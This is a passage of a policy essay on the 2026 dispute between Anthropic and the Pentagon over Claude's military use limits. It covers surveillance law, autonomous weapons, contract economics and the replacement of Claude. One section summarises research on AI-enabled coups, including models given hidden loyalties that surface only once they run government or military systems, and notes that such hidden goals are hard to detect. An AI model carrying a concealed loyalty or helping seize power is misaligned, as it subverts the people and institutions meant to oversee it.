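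Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, also advised technology companies to comply with the government's demands. Fortune (2026) points out that Palantir's AI platform depends on models such as Claude, so the dispute threatened Palantir's business. Luckey's company sells autonomous weapons. These interests don't make either man wrong, but neither is neutral about how much freedom other suppliers should have.

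Thompson makes the most ambitious case for coercion. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it could one day rival the state, and no state will tolerate such an independent power. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson says he does not want the company destroyed, and he admits that AI models do not yet rival the US military.

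Wiblin accepts much of this as a prediction but objects that predictable behaviour can still be wrong. He also argues that Thompson's account does not explain the government's actions. An administration that feared private superweapons would regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for new powers, whereas this one punished a single company and signed agreements with its rivals. A contract clause would not address Thompson's fear, since OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and is still building models as powerful as Anthropic's. If frontier AI companies threaten the state's authority, they do so whether or not they let the Pentagon use their products freely.

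AFPI tries to fill the gap by arguing from reliance. Once a company becomes "materially intertwined" with national security operations, it says, the government may treat uncertainty and conditions as supply chain concerns. The argument has some merit. Electricity companies and railways may not turn customers away at will, because people have to be able to depend on them. But legislatures impose those duties openly and usually give the companies something in return, such as a protected market. Congress has imposed no such duty on AI suppliers.

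The argument also fits the facts poorly. O'Neill writes that Anthropic "later objected to certain categories of use", which suggests that the company imposed conditions only after the Pentagon had come to depend on it. Both restrictions were in the contract before then, and the Trump administration had renewed them. The Pentagon built its work around a product with known limits and then asked for a different product. Some users could also manage without Claude. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping it, because the company did not depend on any single supplier of language models. AFPI would have a much stronger case against a company that concealed its limits until a war began, or that withdrew its model in the middle of one.

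## What is the case for letting suppliers set limits?

Anthropic had far more outside support in court than the Pentagon did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs for the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Some argued that Anthropic was right to restrict what the military could do with Claude, while others argued mainly that the government may not punish a company for its terms, whatever their merits.

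### The maker knows where the model fails

Amodei defended the ban on autonomous weapons mainly by arguing, in his February statement, that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. The usage policy has the same rationale. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

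Even a low error rate matters at the pace of a modern air campaign. The US military struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the war with Iran. If a model chose targets at that rate and got, say, 99 per cent of them right, it would still choose three or four wrong ones every day. Human planners make mistakes too, so a model's error rate should be compared with theirs. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas mistakes vary from person to person, so an enemy who found a flaw could exploit it against every weapon that relied on the model at once.

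Much of the risk from an autonomous weapon falls on civilians, who have not agreed to it. This weakens the argument, made by the Pentagon's defenders, that Anthropic should give a warning and let commanders take the risk. That approach is reasonable when the people who accept a risk also bear it, as test pilots do.

A bigger weakness is that Anthropic is judging its own product. Amodei's statement gave no error rates, and his argument would be much stronger if it included rates that an outside tester had confirmed. The argument may also stop being valid as AI improves, because he wrote about what AI can do "today". If a later Claude made fewer targeting mistakes than trained officers, its competence would become a reason to use it.

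The reliability of AI is also a concern in surveillance. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that American police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them. But the two groups worry more about surveillance that works as intended.

### The law was written before the technology

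Many privacy laws date from a time when nobody could analyse all the information a government could collect. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a government that records every conversation held in public. He thinks this would probably be constitutional. In the past, the recordings would have been nearly useless because no agency could have listened to them all, but an AI system could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens.

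Agencies already buy data, so this example is less hypothetical. Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of phone location and web browsing records on ten million Americans and has a model write a profile of each person. The table shows how the law treats each step, based mostly on a March 2026 account by the ACLU and CDT.

| Step | Main rules | Does the law permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency buys the records from a data broker | The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain records held by communications companies, but does not cover brokers. The Pentagon says the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) does not cover purchases either. | Yes, on the Pentagon's reading |
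| It keeps the records on Americans | A 2016 Pentagon manual allows staff to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe the department needs it. Information for sale counts as publicly available. | Yes, on the Pentagon's reading |
| Analysts search the records | At the Defense Intelligence Agency, internal approval is enough. | Yes, on the Pentagon's reading |
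| A model works out who owns each phone | No statute deals specifically with this use of AI. | Probably |
| The model writes profiles of millions of people | The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers purchased data. | Disputed |
| An official uses the profiles to punish critics | The First Amendment forbids it. | No |

The first three steps have happened. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to military customers. US Special Operations Command bought access to a tool that lets the user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. Several parts of the Pentagon have also bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

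In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had been buying phone location data for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database and had approved searches of it five times in that period. That is hardly mass surveillance, but the agency was relying on human analysts, who have limited time.

A model removes much of that limit. The records usually come without names, but a phone that is at one house every night and at a school on weekdays probably belongs to someone who works at the school. An analyst could confirm the name from property records in a few minutes. A model could do the same for every phone in the database, then add what each owner reads online and whom they meet.

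The constitutional dispute is over *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's past locations from a phone company. A year of location data reveals far more. Government lawyers reply that *Carpenter* concerned records the police had demanded, and that the seller of purchased data has consented. They also say that intelligence work may follow different rules. The Court had not settled the question when the two groups wrote. In June 2026 Amodei still described bulk purchases as legal.

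An "any lawful use" clause would therefore let the agency proceed at least until a court ruled against it, whereas Anthropic's restriction would forbid the project from the start.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the law is so permissive. In an interview, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), he argued that large-scale AI analysis of Americans' sensitive data is at odds with the Fourth Amendment, even though neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed the question. If he is right, "any lawful use" already excludes the project. But government lawyers would make the first decision, probably in secret. After the September 2001 attacks, they secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public could not read their reasoning until years later. Even people who can prove that an agency watched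 them may get no ruling, because the government can ask the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

Rules that the executive writes for itself can also disappear quickly. EPIC points out that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. The new memorandum has no equivalent.

A defender of the Pentagon can answer that the law on data purchases reflects a choice by Congress, which has known about them for years. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. A company that forbids the practice anyway is siding with those who have so far failed to change the law. This is a good argument about purchases but a weaker one about the profiles, because legislators who tolerated a few searches by analysts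 did not thereby agree to let agencies keep a file on everyone.

### Fewer people who could refuse

A government that wanted to watch its whole population used to need an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million people. Any of them could work slowly, warn a target or talk to a journalist.

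Amodei argues in his January essay that autocracies are limited by how inhumane their staff are willing to be, and that AI could remove this limit. His main fear about AI weapons is "having too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

South Korea showed in December 2024 how much this cooperation can matter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where legislators were gathering to overturn the declaration. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he did not comply. They voted, and martial law ended within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly. Autonomous drones would have carried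 out the same order unless someone had designed them not to.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone with access to a model's training, such as a company executive, could give it a loyalty that stayed hidden until the model was running much of the government or army. Or a group with sole access to a model far better than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems and develop new weapons.

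Davidson and colleagues' argument is a forecast, based on past coups and assumptions about future AI. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and armies still need people to load, fuel and repair nearly everything. The possibility that a model has secret loyalties is as much a reason to distrust suppliers as governments, particularly since testers who can only send a model prompts are bad at finding hidden goals. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid help with coups in their government contracts and in the documents that set out how a model should behave. They also want governments to supervise developers more closely and to buy military AI from several of them.

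A contract term alone would do little, because a president willing to overthrow the constitution would ignore it and Anthropic could not enforce it. The limit would have to be part of the model to stop him.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a limit of this kind: developers should build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They think this matters most for agents that work for the government. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and may go to prison for obeying it. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and if its developers have trained it only to do what its user wants, it becomes what they call an "AI henchman".

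In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei similarly suggests that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. He would also ban their use against people inside the United States.

A law-following model would enforce rules made by elected legislators, which largely answers the complaint that nobody voted for Anthropic. But it can be hard to decide what the law requires. A president attempting a coup would probably have a legal opinion supporting his orders, and an enemy might try to disable a weapon with a forged court order. Developers could borrow the rule that American troops follow and have the model presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal. A model trained that way should refuse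 to fire on legislators, but it would probably write the ten million profiles, because the law on them is unsettled. The proposal therefore helps much more against a coup than against surveillance that the law does not yet clearly cover.

### The right to turn a customer down

A supplier is free to choose its customers and terms whether or not its limits are wise. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted the distribution of several of its products to keep prisons from using them in lethal injections. Execution was legal in many American states under laws passed by elected legislators. Pfizer claimed authority only over its own sales, not over sentencing. Some states found other sources of drugs or authorised other methods, such as nitrogen gas.

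The former judges made a similar point about Anthropic, writing in a brief quoted by KVIA that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". Former national security officials argued, in a brief excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the First Amendment protects a company's "conscientious beliefs regarding the dangers of certain uses of its system". They also cited the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are punishments imposed without a trial. Courts have mostly applied that ban to acts of legislatures, so it is a less certain protection against a defense secretary.

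Twenty-two former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the army, navy and air force, asked a court to block the designation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a separate letter warning of a "dangerous precedent", according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. The signatures are good evidence that experienced officials thought the punishment was wrong, but weak evidence for the two restrictions, because someone can oppose the designation and still want the Pentagon to buy from another supplier.

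Freedom of contract also protects a supplier that wants no limits, so it is not evidence that supplier limits make anyone safer. It doesn't guarantee that a court will enforce a limit either. *AI Terms of Use* (2025), a law journal article, describes the enforceability of use restrictions as "complicated", partly because the law treats intellectual property differently from real property (land and buildings). Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was probably easier to enforce than terms that reach a user through several other companies.

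### Are a company's values the right safeguard?

Even supporters of supplier limits tend to describe them as a stopgap. Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic; Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counts 37 signatories. A blog reposted part of the brief under the misleading title *Legal Brief by OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (2026). The employees wrote that no comprehensive federal law governs how military and intelligence agencies use AI at home, and that no enforceable legal standard governs when an autonomous weapon may attack. They argued that these gaps make developers' contractual and technical limits more important. By that reasoning, the limits would matter less if Congress acted.

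Amodei's January essay lists AI companies among the actors he worries about because they have data centres, expertise and daily contact with millions of people, though he ranks them below China and other governments. In June he wrote that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants Congress to stop the bulk purchase of Americans' data. By his account, Anthropic's values are an available safeguard, but public institutions would provide better ones.

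That concedes much of the objection that companies are unelected, though the government can still try another way when a company declines to help. Sam Altman raised a related worry about motive. Fortune (2026) reports that, in an apparent reference to Anthropic, he called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The dates do not fit that explanation well, because the two restrictions had applied to Claude's military users since they first got access in 2024, under President Biden.

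The objection that a company can change its mind is harder to answer. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes spending months asking senior people to help keep the company's commitment against "killer robots", and nearly all declined. Anthropic gave up most of its original restrictions on military use during three months of negotiation. A contract is more durable than a pledge because both parties must agree to change it, but here the other party wanted the change, and a future chief executive who needed the revenue could quickly agree to it.

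Critics also suspect commercial motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its Pentagon contract. A reputation for caution probably helps sell Claude to banks and hospitals. But refusing Hegseth put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, which made little commercial sense unless Amodei expected to win. Mixed motives matter less when a company keeps a promise at a high cost, but they matter more if the cost later becomes too high.

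The most practical objection is that another supplier will take the work. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. If the new supplier's limits are weaker, Anthropic has lost a customer and the public is less protected. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought it "very naïve" to hope that OpenAI's contract would keep the government within democratic bounds, because officials can interpret "applicable laws" in extreme ways.

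Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. OpenAI listed red lines much like Anthropic's, and after a public outcry it added a term on purchased data. It might have done neither if Anthropic had signed quietly. Some OpenAI staff have similar concerns. One researcher, writing personally in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), called harm to democracy one of the most important risks of AI and would rather have left weapons and spying to other companies. If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace one of them. But competitors who agreed to refuse a customer could be breaking antitrust law, so each company would have to decide alone, knowing that a rival might sign.

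### Are two restrictions too few?

Other critics think Anthropic refused too little. In Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights, Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026), several groups object to AI-assisted targeting in general. Anthropic permits it as long as a person makes the final decision, as an officer may have done before the strike on the school in Minab. The groups' brief warns that Anthropic's executives could be prosecuted over war crimes committed with Claude. The groups hold that neither the company nor the Pentagon may define lawful targeting for itself, and they want the courts to restrain both.

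The surveillance restriction is also narrow, since it protects only Americans. ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic did not object to Claude being used on information collected under FISA. One part of that act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Under it, the government has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who communicate with the targets. Agencies keep the Americans' messages for years and can search them without a warrant.

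Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, described another gap in her interview with Hendrix. Data brokers or companies that read licence plates might come to prefer Claude over other software, and the government could then buy their results. Anthropic would have kept its promise about the Pentagon, even though its model had done much of the same work before the government bought the results. Duffy did not see how Anthropic would find out.

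Anthropic can reply that a short list of limits is easier to define and defend. It had already dropped restrictions that got in the way of ordinary military work, and a supplier that banned all help with targeting would have had little to offer a headquarters at war. Each further restriction would have strengthened the Pentagon's complaint that a company was making military policy. This is a fair defence of choosing two limits, but it means Anthropic based its choice partly on what a military customer might accept. Toh concluded that the dispute had shown "the limits of leaning on a company" to enforce restrictions that belong in the Constitution and the law.

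## Does pressure or partnership get a state better AI?

A government may have the right to pressure a supplier and still get worse AI than it could have had. If it instead accepts all of the supplier's terms, it may come to depend on a product it cannot replace. Economists have studied both problems since the 1970s, and two of their ideas help explain how Anthropic and the Pentagon behaved.

### Contracts cannot cover everything

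No contract can list everything that might happen, so somebody has to decide whatever it leaves open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built the theory of incomplete contracts on this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They called the power to make those decisions "residual rights of control" and argued that who holds it affects how much each side puts into the relationship. A company will hesitate to improve a product if the customer alone can decide what happens to the improvement, and a customer will hesitate to build its operations around something the company controls. Grossman and Hart concluded that control should usually go to the side whose effort matters more to the result.

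An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon decide on any lawful use that nobody foresaw. The terms Anthropic was offering by February 2026 gave it nearly as much discretion, since they ruled out only two uses. The two sides disagreed about those uses and about who would decide doubtful cases, such as whether searching a few thousand Americans' records counts as "mass" surveillance.

Neither version of the contract determines how good the next model will be at military work. A contract can require Anthropic to deliver the next Claude, but can't easily require the company's engineers to do their best to make the model understand intercepted Persian radio traffic. The Pentagon's effort matters too, because officers have to learn how a model behaves and fit it into their work. If Grossman and Hart are right, a buyer that insists on making every decision should expect less voluntary effort from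 its supplier.

### Once one side depends on the other

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the related problem of hold-up in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can demand a lower price, and the owner is better off accepting anything above $3,500 than leasing to the other customer. The owner can therefore lose up to $2,000 a day. An owner who expects this may decide not to buy the press.

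Hold-up can also work against the publisher. If a newspaper has to go out tonight and no other press is free, the press owner can raise the price.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were both exposed in this way. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of security vetting and trained Claude Gov for national security users, work it could not have sold to a bank. The Pentagon had let Palantir build Maven's workflows around Claude. In September 2026 Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, told Vincent and other reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not there had been a dispute.

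Anthropic could have exploited that reliance in the months before the Iran war by raising its price or adding restrictions. There is no sign that it did, and it gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. The Pentagon may have had good reasons for reopening the deal, but another company deciding whether to train a special military model will notice that the Pentagon demanded new terms after the work was done.

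Hegseth's threats also went beyond the hold-up that Klein, Crawford and Alchian described. In their example, a publisher can refuse to pay the owner of a printing press, but the owner can still lease the press to someone else for $3,500. A supply chain risk designation also drives away some of the AI company's other customers.

### What the contract was worth to Anthropic

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of up to $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, the agreement would have provided about 1.8 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15 per cent a year later.

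Lockheed Martin makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, so the government can put great pressure on the company just by threatening to buy less. The same threat put very little pressure on Anthropic, which probably helps explain why Hegseth turned to stronger threats.

Anthropic had much more to lose from other customers than from the agreement itself. It told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the Pentagon. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times what the agreement could have paid in a year. Fortune's growth figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so $2 billion was more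 than two-fifths of that quarter's revenue. Even if the company overstated the loss tenfold, it would still equal the agreement's two-year ceiling.

The loss could be so large because contractors may struggle to separate their military work from their other uses of Claude. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that a contractor has to ask whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". If its programmers used Claude to write part of a logistics system, the contractor may not be able to tell which lines came from the model. It may be safest to stop using Claude altogether, even for customers who have nothing to do with the military. Anthropic could then lose a large account because of one small Pentagon contract.

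Hegseth's boycott would have made that course mandatory. The closest precedent, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, was the ban on equipment from Huawei and certain other companies, which also covered contractors' work for private customers. But Congress had written that ban into law.

Some of the damage came before any measures were enforced. Within weeks, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, many with a view to ending it, and investors raised concerns with Anthropic. These reactions evidently did not cripple the company, whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But the March injunction stopped the widest measures early, so the company's growth does not show that those measures would have been harmless.

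### What draws companies to defence work

The most detailed survey on this question predates the dispute. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a military lawyer writing a doctoral thesis, asked American AI companies what they thought of the Pentagon as a customer. He invited 370 companies whose products might have a defence use. Of these, 111 completed the survey, and he interviewed people from 15 of them.

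| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon is an attractive customer | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| We trust the Pentagon to use AI ethically | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| We are comfortable with the Pentagon using our product for lethal purposes | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Working for the Pentagon may hurt our business | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| The Pentagon's contract terms are easy to understand | 16% | 13% | 71% |
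| With identical terms and process, the military would be a more attractive customer than a commercial buyer | 54% | 33% | 14% |

The main obstacle for these companies was the Pentagon's buying process, and few objected to military work itself. Sixty-six per cent said it was "extremely important" to discuss the problem with the product's intended users before a contract, and 68 per cent said the same of discussing it during the contract. Most also thought it extremely important to negotiate intellectual property rights and to receive the contract and the money quickly.

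Bowne recommended wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules and let the two sides negotiate nearly every term. The Pentagon used one with Anthropic in 2025, so it had already adopted much of the collaborative approach before it turned to threats.

The survey is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to pressure. The participants were volunteers, and about 84 per cent of the companies were small by the government's definition. A quarter of the companies earned at least 70 per cent of their revenue from the Pentagon, and all the participants knew that Bowne worked for it. He finished in February 2023, before the Pentagon designated any American company a supply chain risk. Most respondents were executives, whereas the protests at Google came largely from other staff.

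Google gave up Project Maven after the first of those protests but signed its 2026 contract for classified work despite the second. Staff opposition can evidently make it harder for a company to take on military work, but it no longer seems to decide whether the company does so.

TechNet and three other trade associations predicted that pressure would drive companies away. They wrote that their members would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk if an agency could turn a dispute over contract terms into a security finding. They did not say how many companies had left or declined to bid. They were also arguing for one side, and Google and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic, belong to one of the associations.

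The largest suppliers have so far done the opposite of what the associations predicted. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Google and xAI also accepted versions of the clause. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that defence AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors. When a large customer excludes one supplier, the chance to replace it can outweigh the other suppliers' fear of being next.

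The associations could still be right in the longer run, since a company that decides never to sell to the Pentagon has no reason to announce it.

### What it cost to replace Claude

Many users expected the replacement to go badly. StratNews Global's *‘Anthropic’s Claude Model The Best,’ Pentagon Staffers Reluctant To Give It Up* reports that Pentagon staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it had written prompts and automated workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a Pentagon technologist as saying that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. In Fine Day Radio's *Military Resists Pentagon Order to Drop Popular AI Tool Despite Security Concerns*, Joe Saunders, head of a government contractor,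 said certifying new systems could take 12 to 18 months.

Replacing Claude took about seven months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". Palantir's chief technology officer said on 11 October that the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). The Pentagon missed its early September deadline by a few weeks but finished much sooner than Saunders had predicted.

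Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the effort to remove Claude, and Sankar's company had done the work on Maven, so both had reason to call it a success. The comparison was also uneven, because it set new versions of ChatGPT against a Claude model from before the ban. Nobody has published a fair test, which would use the newest model from each company on the same classified tasks.

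An unnamed official was less positive, telling Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office portal, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to connect the AI to an email inbox. The complaint is mainly about slow government IT, which a dispute with a supplier does not cause or fix.

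OpenAI's experience supports that reading. The company was willing and had signed the Pentagon's terms, and in June it expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

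Replacing a model also carries risks that are harder to see. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to check. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the concern of Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much. In the first months with a new model, staff may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The switch was happening in the same year as a war, in a system that recommends targets. Nobody has reported a resulting error, but an outsider would probably not hear of one.

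There is no published figure for the cost of replacing Claude. The trade associations wrote that some of their members would need at least six months of development work to replace it, and that many had found no good substitute for some tasks. Contractors had to pay for this work before they knew whether the courts would uphold the designation, and they may pass some of the cost on to the Pentagon in later prices.

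### Competition without punishment

The Pentagon gained the ability to switch between several models. Sankar listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said users choose among them. But the Pentagon could have gained this ability without punishing anyone. In July 2025, seven months before the ultimatum, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had chosen Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If it had brought the other three onto its classified networks sooner, it would have had less to fear from Anthropic's terms.

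The US Air Force used competition in this way against Pratt & Whitney, which in the 1970s was the only maker of engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. The Air Force was unhappy with the engine's reliability and the company's response, so it paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 it gave General Electric about three-quarters of the next year's order. Pratt & Whitney improved its engine and offered better guarantees. It remained a supplier throughout, so the Air Force could keep the two companies competing.

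The Pentagon cancelled an alternative engine for the F-35 in 2011, largely to save money. A second frontier model costs it much less, because commercial customers have already paid for most of the development. The Pentagon still has to test each model and connect it to military systems, but that costs far less than developing one.

Hegseth could have set a deadline for moving to several suppliers without calling any of them a security risk. A defender of his approach can fairly argue that only an order with a deadline would have made people move. Staff who liked Claude were delaying even after the order, and without one they might have put off testing other models for years.

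The change has also made the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir. Palantir benefits when models are interchangeable, because customers can then replace any model more easily than they can replace Palantir. Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. Even if he is exaggerating, a headquarters that has reassigned those 50 people will be in a weak position to negotiate when the Maven contract is up for renewal.

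So far, pressure has harmed the Pentagon less than Claude's users feared. But the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and apart from the signatures on the clause, it is hard to name a benefit of the pressure that ordinary competition could not have provided.

### What a reluctant supplier might hold back

The theory of incomplete contracts suggests that any lasting harm from pressuring a supplier would be hard to see. Frontier companies build their models mainly for commercial customers, so a bitter dispute with the Pentagon will hardly change how capable the next general model is. But an aggrieved supplier could move its best engineers to other projects, deliver the military version late, or disclose less about where the model fails, which only its own researchers may know.

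No public evidence shows that any company has done this. Anthropic even did the reverse by sharing Mythos with government partners while it was suing the government. It also said it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Its motives may have been mixed, since a company fighting a designation benefits from looking indispensable. But its cooperation is evidence against the idea that a company under pressure simply stops cooperating.

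Any change in the other suppliers' behaviour would be harder to detect, because nobody knows what they would have offered under a gentler policy. The number of companies that bid for classified AI work and the number of cleared engineers each supplier assigns to it would be useful signs. The Pentagon could also publish how long each company's newest model takes to reach classified networks after its public release, a delay Hegseth wants to cut to 30 days. It would have to separate the time the supplier took to deliver the model from the time the Pentagon's testers took to approve it.

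## How do other democracies acquire military AI?

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because it is an American company. Other democracies also get much of their most capable AI from American companies, but they cannot compel those companies to supply it. They have to protect themselves through contracts or develop suppliers at home.

### France and Mistral

France relies mainly on Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models. The French armed forces ministry signed a first cooperation protocol with Mistral in March 2025, and a three-year framework agreement followed in December. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. The models will run on French infrastructure,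 and Mistral will train them further on defence data.

The French Ministry of Defense did not disclose the value of its contract with Mistral AI, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Army Recognition expects staff to use the models mostly to summarise reports and translate manuals. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, lists more ambitious uses, including planning naval missions and running a robotics unit called Pendragon. Mistral AI says in *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) that it is also working with AMIAD on embedded systems, meaning AI that runs inside the equipment.

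Mistral lets defence ministries set the limits on how they use its AI. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy to decide than a company does, and that Mistral's responsibility is to choose its customers. A supplier that takes this view can exercise judgement only before it signs a contract. Mistral's customers include the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, and defence provides 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue.

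The French government sets its own limits. Since 2021 it has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, a policy similar to one of Anthropic's two restrictions, but a French minister could change it without Mistral's consent.

In a dispute, the ministry could keep running the models it already had, but Mistral could refuse to supply new ones. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models under licences that let anyone go on using them. The ministry's rights to Mistral's closed models after the three years depend on unpublished contract terms.

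France accepts less capable AI in exchange for this independence. Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones. In May 2026 the company was still developing a cybersecurity product for European firms that had no access to Anthropic's Mythos.

The French approach is also hard to share with allies. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, failed to win European funding because it seemed too French. France's neighbours have little reason to prefer depending on Paris over Washington unless they share in the work and the control.

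France does not want to depend on a few domestic companies either. Its procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can integrate AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026).

### Germany's drone makers

Helsing, Germany's best-known military AI company, was founded in Munich in 2021. It develops software for attack drones and combat aircraft, which is much narrower than a frontier model. Helsing says it sells only to democracies, so it too limits who can buy its products more than how they can use them. In February 2025 it agreed to develop defence models with Mistral.

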